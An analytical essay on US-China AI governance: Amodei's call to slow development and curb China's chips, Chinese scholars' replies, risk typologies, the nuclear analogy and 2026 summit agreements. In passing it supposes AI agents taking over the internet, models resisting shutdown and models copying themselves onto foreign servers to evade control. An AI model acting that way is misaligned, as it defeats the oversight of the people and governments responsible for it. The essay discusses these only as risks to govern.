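In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down worldwide and for the United States to keep advanced chips from China. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, replied the next day with an editorial that called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook", Castillo and Chan report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a milder response, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun asked all parties to work together and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

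A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by distillation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted to monopolize the industry.

Chinese academics express a more general suspicion of how Americans frame AI risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University asks why experts who agree that AI threatens human survival still cannot get governments to cooperate, and answers that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition". Dong argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong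 University write in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Nuclear Analogy Trap") that American hawks promote comparisons with the Cold War to mobilise voters and justify a hard line on China.

Dong argues that China, too, uses AI safety for its own ends, calling it a "global public good" to challenge Western dominance. Companies do the same when they choose safety benchmarks that suit their own methods.

These claims are about motives, and a self-serving warning can still be true. Anthropic would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. Zeng Yi and the state research institute CAICT would not, but they also warn that AI could escape human control. Dong accepts that the dangers are real however people describe them. A chip ban could still be the wrong response to a real danger.

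### Amodei's case for slowing down

In an essay, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

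In November Amodei proposed a plan for American legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The two halves of the proposal depend on each other. If a Chinese lead would be dangerous, American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A 90-day pause would leave them three months ahead if their lead were six months, but more than two months behind if it were three weeks. Some analysts thought Kimi K3 had cut the lead to weeks, so on this reasoning the United States must either slow China down or persuade it to slow down too. Amodei wants both, and writes that pacing development worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

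A Chinese reader can make the same argument with the countries reversed. If an American lead is dangerous, China cannot slow down unless somebody slows the United States. The argument gives each government a reason to hold the other back and to expect the same treatment. It also assumes that American companies would spend the extra time on safety. President Trump weakened that assumption the day after the first essay appeared, when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls to slow the industry.

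Later events gave the Chinese critics some support. Within ten weeks of the first essay, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, as Amodei had asked, but it had passed no law to slow American companies, which was also part of the programme. This does not show that the essay caused the rule or that Amodei was insincere about safety.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would see an obvious problem if Washington wanted its help with frontier safety while restricting China's compute. She asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Several Chinese scholars have suggested answers.

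### Qi Haotian's four kinds of AI relations

Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at Peking University, argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") that countries' behaviour on AI depends on the risk in question and is not simply competitive or cooperative. Qi classifies risks by how much harm they could do (their level) and how easily people can identify them, for example through tests. The level excludes probability because Qi thinks it overlaps with identifiability.

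| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to identify | **Joint prevention:** rivals cooperate to avoid a disaster, as with AI and nuclear weapons | **Joint development:** countries share technology and standards, as in Chinese-German digital factories |
| Harder to identify | **Race and confrontation:** each side fears the other's intentions, as with autonomous weapons | **Cautious separation:** countries go their own way, as with the electricity that AI uses |

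Even governments that distrust each other can recognize a serious danger they share when it is visible, but when it is obscure, each suspects the other of hiding something or seeking an advantage. Qi expects relations to change as better technology and more data make risks easier to identify. So if safety tests by both Chinese and American evaluators showed that a type of model resists shutdown, the two governments might work together to prevent that danger instead of suspecting each other over it.

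Qi adds that governments may disagree about how serious a risk is. China and the European Union treat data security as a high risk, while the United States relies more on companies to regulate themselves. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States, and the two sides replaced it only after Washington strengthened its protections.

Supply cut-offs, the main concern of the self-reliance camp, do not fit this scheme well because foreign governments impose them deliberately. China regards them as a risk, but Washington uses them as a policy tool, so better tests would not make Washington any keener to prevent them. If negotiators put chip supplies and loss of control on the same agenda, the conflict of interests over chips could easily delay agreement on loss of control, which endangers both sides.

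One weakness of the theory is that Qi chose the cases because they were typical of each category, so they illustrate the scheme but cannot test it. Qi also puts AI in military command and decision-making under confrontation, but AI in nuclear forces under joint prevention. Nuclear risks are not obviously easier to identify. Governments may simply fear them more, or Qi may have put them under joint prevention partly because leaders have already agreed on them.

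### Limits of the nuclear comparison

People who want international control of AI often compare it with nuclear technology. Su and Jia think the comparison misleads governments about both the technology and the politics.

Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities, which inspectors can monitor. AI developers rely on widely shared research and open code, and their products have far more uses. Su and Jia say a nuclear regulator faces "asymmetric information" (信息不对称), because it knows what the danger is but not where to find it. They say AI regulators and developers face "shared ignorance" (共同无知), because neither can predict what will go wrong. Two governments would therefore struggle to agree on a red line, because neither could describe the danger it should cover.

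The political comparison treats China as a new Soviet Union. Su and Jia object that the Soviet and American economies had few ties, whereas China and the United States depend on each other for trade and technology. They see Cold War thinking in the American licensing rules of January 2025, which they call an attempt to build a "technology blockade circle" (科技封锁圈). They think blockades make the other side develop substitutes faster.

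They also warn that nuclear-style controls on AI would remind people of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits what latecomers may do. Countries might then rush to develop AI before the rules became fixed. This helps explain why a call for restraint can strengthen the case for self-reliance. China is one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, so it knows the advantage of being inside such a group when the rules are made.

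Su and Jia are persuasive about models and algorithms, but less so about hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and officials can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. That makes chips more like enriched uranium than code is. The nuclear comparison may therefore suit an agreement on the largest training runs, even if it suits few other uses of AI.

Dong would give up the search for a single global framework and let countries try different systems and learn from one another. This would work for rules on labelling or bias, where one country's mistakes mostly affect its own people. It would not be enough for a model that can copy itself onto foreign servers, because other countries would need a warning whatever their own rules were.

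### Terrorists and criminals as a common concern

In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, six papers on how terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups might misuse AI. The centre had discussed the subject with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich the month before. The centre does research for Chinese ministries, but the authors write under their own names.

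The subject suits cooperation because neither government is the threat. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, sees reason for hope because both countries face the threat, it is more technical than ideological, and the aim is to prevent the most dangerous uses of AI rather than to limit the other country's abilities. Qi, who contributed a paper, writes that cooperating is not a concession to a geopolitical rival. Qi suggests starting small, with similar safeguards on model outputs about chemistry and biology, limited exchanges between regulators and researchers, and unofficial exercises in which experts from both countries work through an imagined crisis.

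Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, blames some of the difficulty on a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" in Britain and the United States. Xiao argues that cooperation becomes harder when national security dominates the discussion. Both words are *anquan* in Chinese, so Xiao has to add the English name of Britain's renamed institute to show the change.

Xiao asks governments to define real national security risks clearly, so that the concept does not expand and displace cooperation. Xiao is criticizing Western governments, but the criticism applies at least as well to China's holistic national security concept, which treats both a chip shortage and a loss of control over an AI model as national security issues.

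More surprisingly, Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the centre, wants multilateral export controls to cover highly capable models and key equipment. Sun thinks existing American controls serve mainly to win a technological competition but also help keep powerful models from unidentified users. Sun also thinks cloud companies should check who is training large models on their computers. Sun cites the American rules of January 2025 as a partial example, while Su and Jia condemn them. Chinese scholars can therefore reject export controls aimed at China and still accept export controls as a safety measure against terrorists. The difficulty is designing rules that Washington could not also use against ordinary Chinese companies.

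### Where Chinese and American documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mainly from governments and AI companies. They collected the texts in April 2024, read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risks and policies they discussed. They left out international declarations because governments might use them to say what foreigners want to hear. They called an overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

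| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Use of AI to improve safety; consultation with companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
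| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is stronger on ordinary faults than on the dangers that most concern Amodei. Both countries worried about AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. But the standards committee TC260 mentioned this in one 2024 draft and removed it from a later one, and CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents covered models that copy themselves or evade human control much more extensively than Chinese ones did.

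The findings are useful for choosing topics, but they are dated. Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since repealed, but TC260 gave loss of control a prominent place in its 2025 framework. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University, Yao (2026) observes that Western governments have put less emphasis on safety and more on competition. On some risks, Chinese documents may now be closer to the American ones of 2023 than current American policy is.

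The comparison also gives little direct evidence about self-reliance, because it has no category for supply cut-offs. But it does show that Chinese and American institutions were writing about many of the same faults while both governments were dealing with export controls.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American written record is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship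 with China* (2026), which gives only the American government's account and does not bind China.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, although China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained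 how the arrangement would work.

These results are modest, but neither government had to change its chip policy to get them. The November restrictions on overseas data centres came in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Earlier agreements also came close to new restrictions. In November 2023 Xi and President Biden agreed to begin government talks on AI, about a month after Washington tightened its chip rules. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their crisis hotline and agreed on rules to prevent naval accidents while the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union.

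Restrictions may still have weakened or delayed the agreements. Zheng writes that the Geneva talks stalled without real progress because of disagreements over technology, security and strategy, followed by a change of government in Washington. Yao thinks that export controls and rival alliances make cooperation harder. Because these causes operated together, nobody can say how much further the talks would have gone without the chip rules.

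### What each agreement would require

The effect of self-reliance depends on what the governments are trying to agree on:

| Agreement | What each side would have to provide | Would it require an end to export controls or self-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Test methods and results | No |
| Notices of serious incidents | A description of what happened, who is at risk and how to stop it | No |
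| Human control of weapons | A commitment, and perhaps an account of how people approve decisions | No |
| A limit on training the most powerful models | Reliable information about chips and large training runs | Probably some change to both |

Unequal access makes joint testing difficult. American evaluators could download Kimi K3, but Chinese evaluators cannot download Claude. Each country could instead test its own companies' models by agreed methods and exchange the results. To check the methods, both could first test the same open-weight model. If one institute found that the model refused 80 per cent of dangerous requests and the other found 78 per cent, they could have some confidence in each other's work. If the second figure were 40 per cent, they would know they were measuring different things. A government could still hide a bad result for a closed model, but honest results would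 be comparable. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who wrote the first of the Tsinghua papers, goes further and proposes joint tests of frontier models and mutual recognition of evaluation standards.

Incident notices would be easier to introduce, because Chinese law already requires many organisations to report incidents at home. In another of the Tsinghua papers, Li Qiang of China University of Political Science and Law describes 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, including a guide to grading them. A government might still withhold a notice, fearing that its rival would exploit the weakness it revealed or use it to justify a new restriction. The two sides could reduce this fear by limiting what a notice contains. If a model copied itself onto servers in the other country, that country would need to know how the model behaves and how to remove it, but not which chips were used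 to train it.

A promise of human control is easy to make but hard to verify. An officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds takes part in each decision but may not control it. Neither chip sales to China nor Chinese chip factories would make that control easier to check.

The self-reliance view does make it harder to agree on a limit on training. If both countries stopped adding compute while the United States had several times as much, China would be accepting a lasting disadvantage, as Su and Jia warn in their comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verification would also raise the stranglehold problem. One way to enforce a limit is to build chips that report their location, one of the features Chinese regulators cited when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. China would be unlikely to accept such chips from an American supplier. If it used only its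 own chips, foreign governments would lose the sales records that now help them estimate how much compute it has.

American export controls add to the same problem by giving China a stronger reason to rely on chips that outsiders cannot count. A Chinese government that accepted a limit would probably want assurances about future supplies, and an American government would want to inspect Chinese data centres. Neither government has offered what the other would want, but they could begin exchanging test results and incident notices without these concessions.
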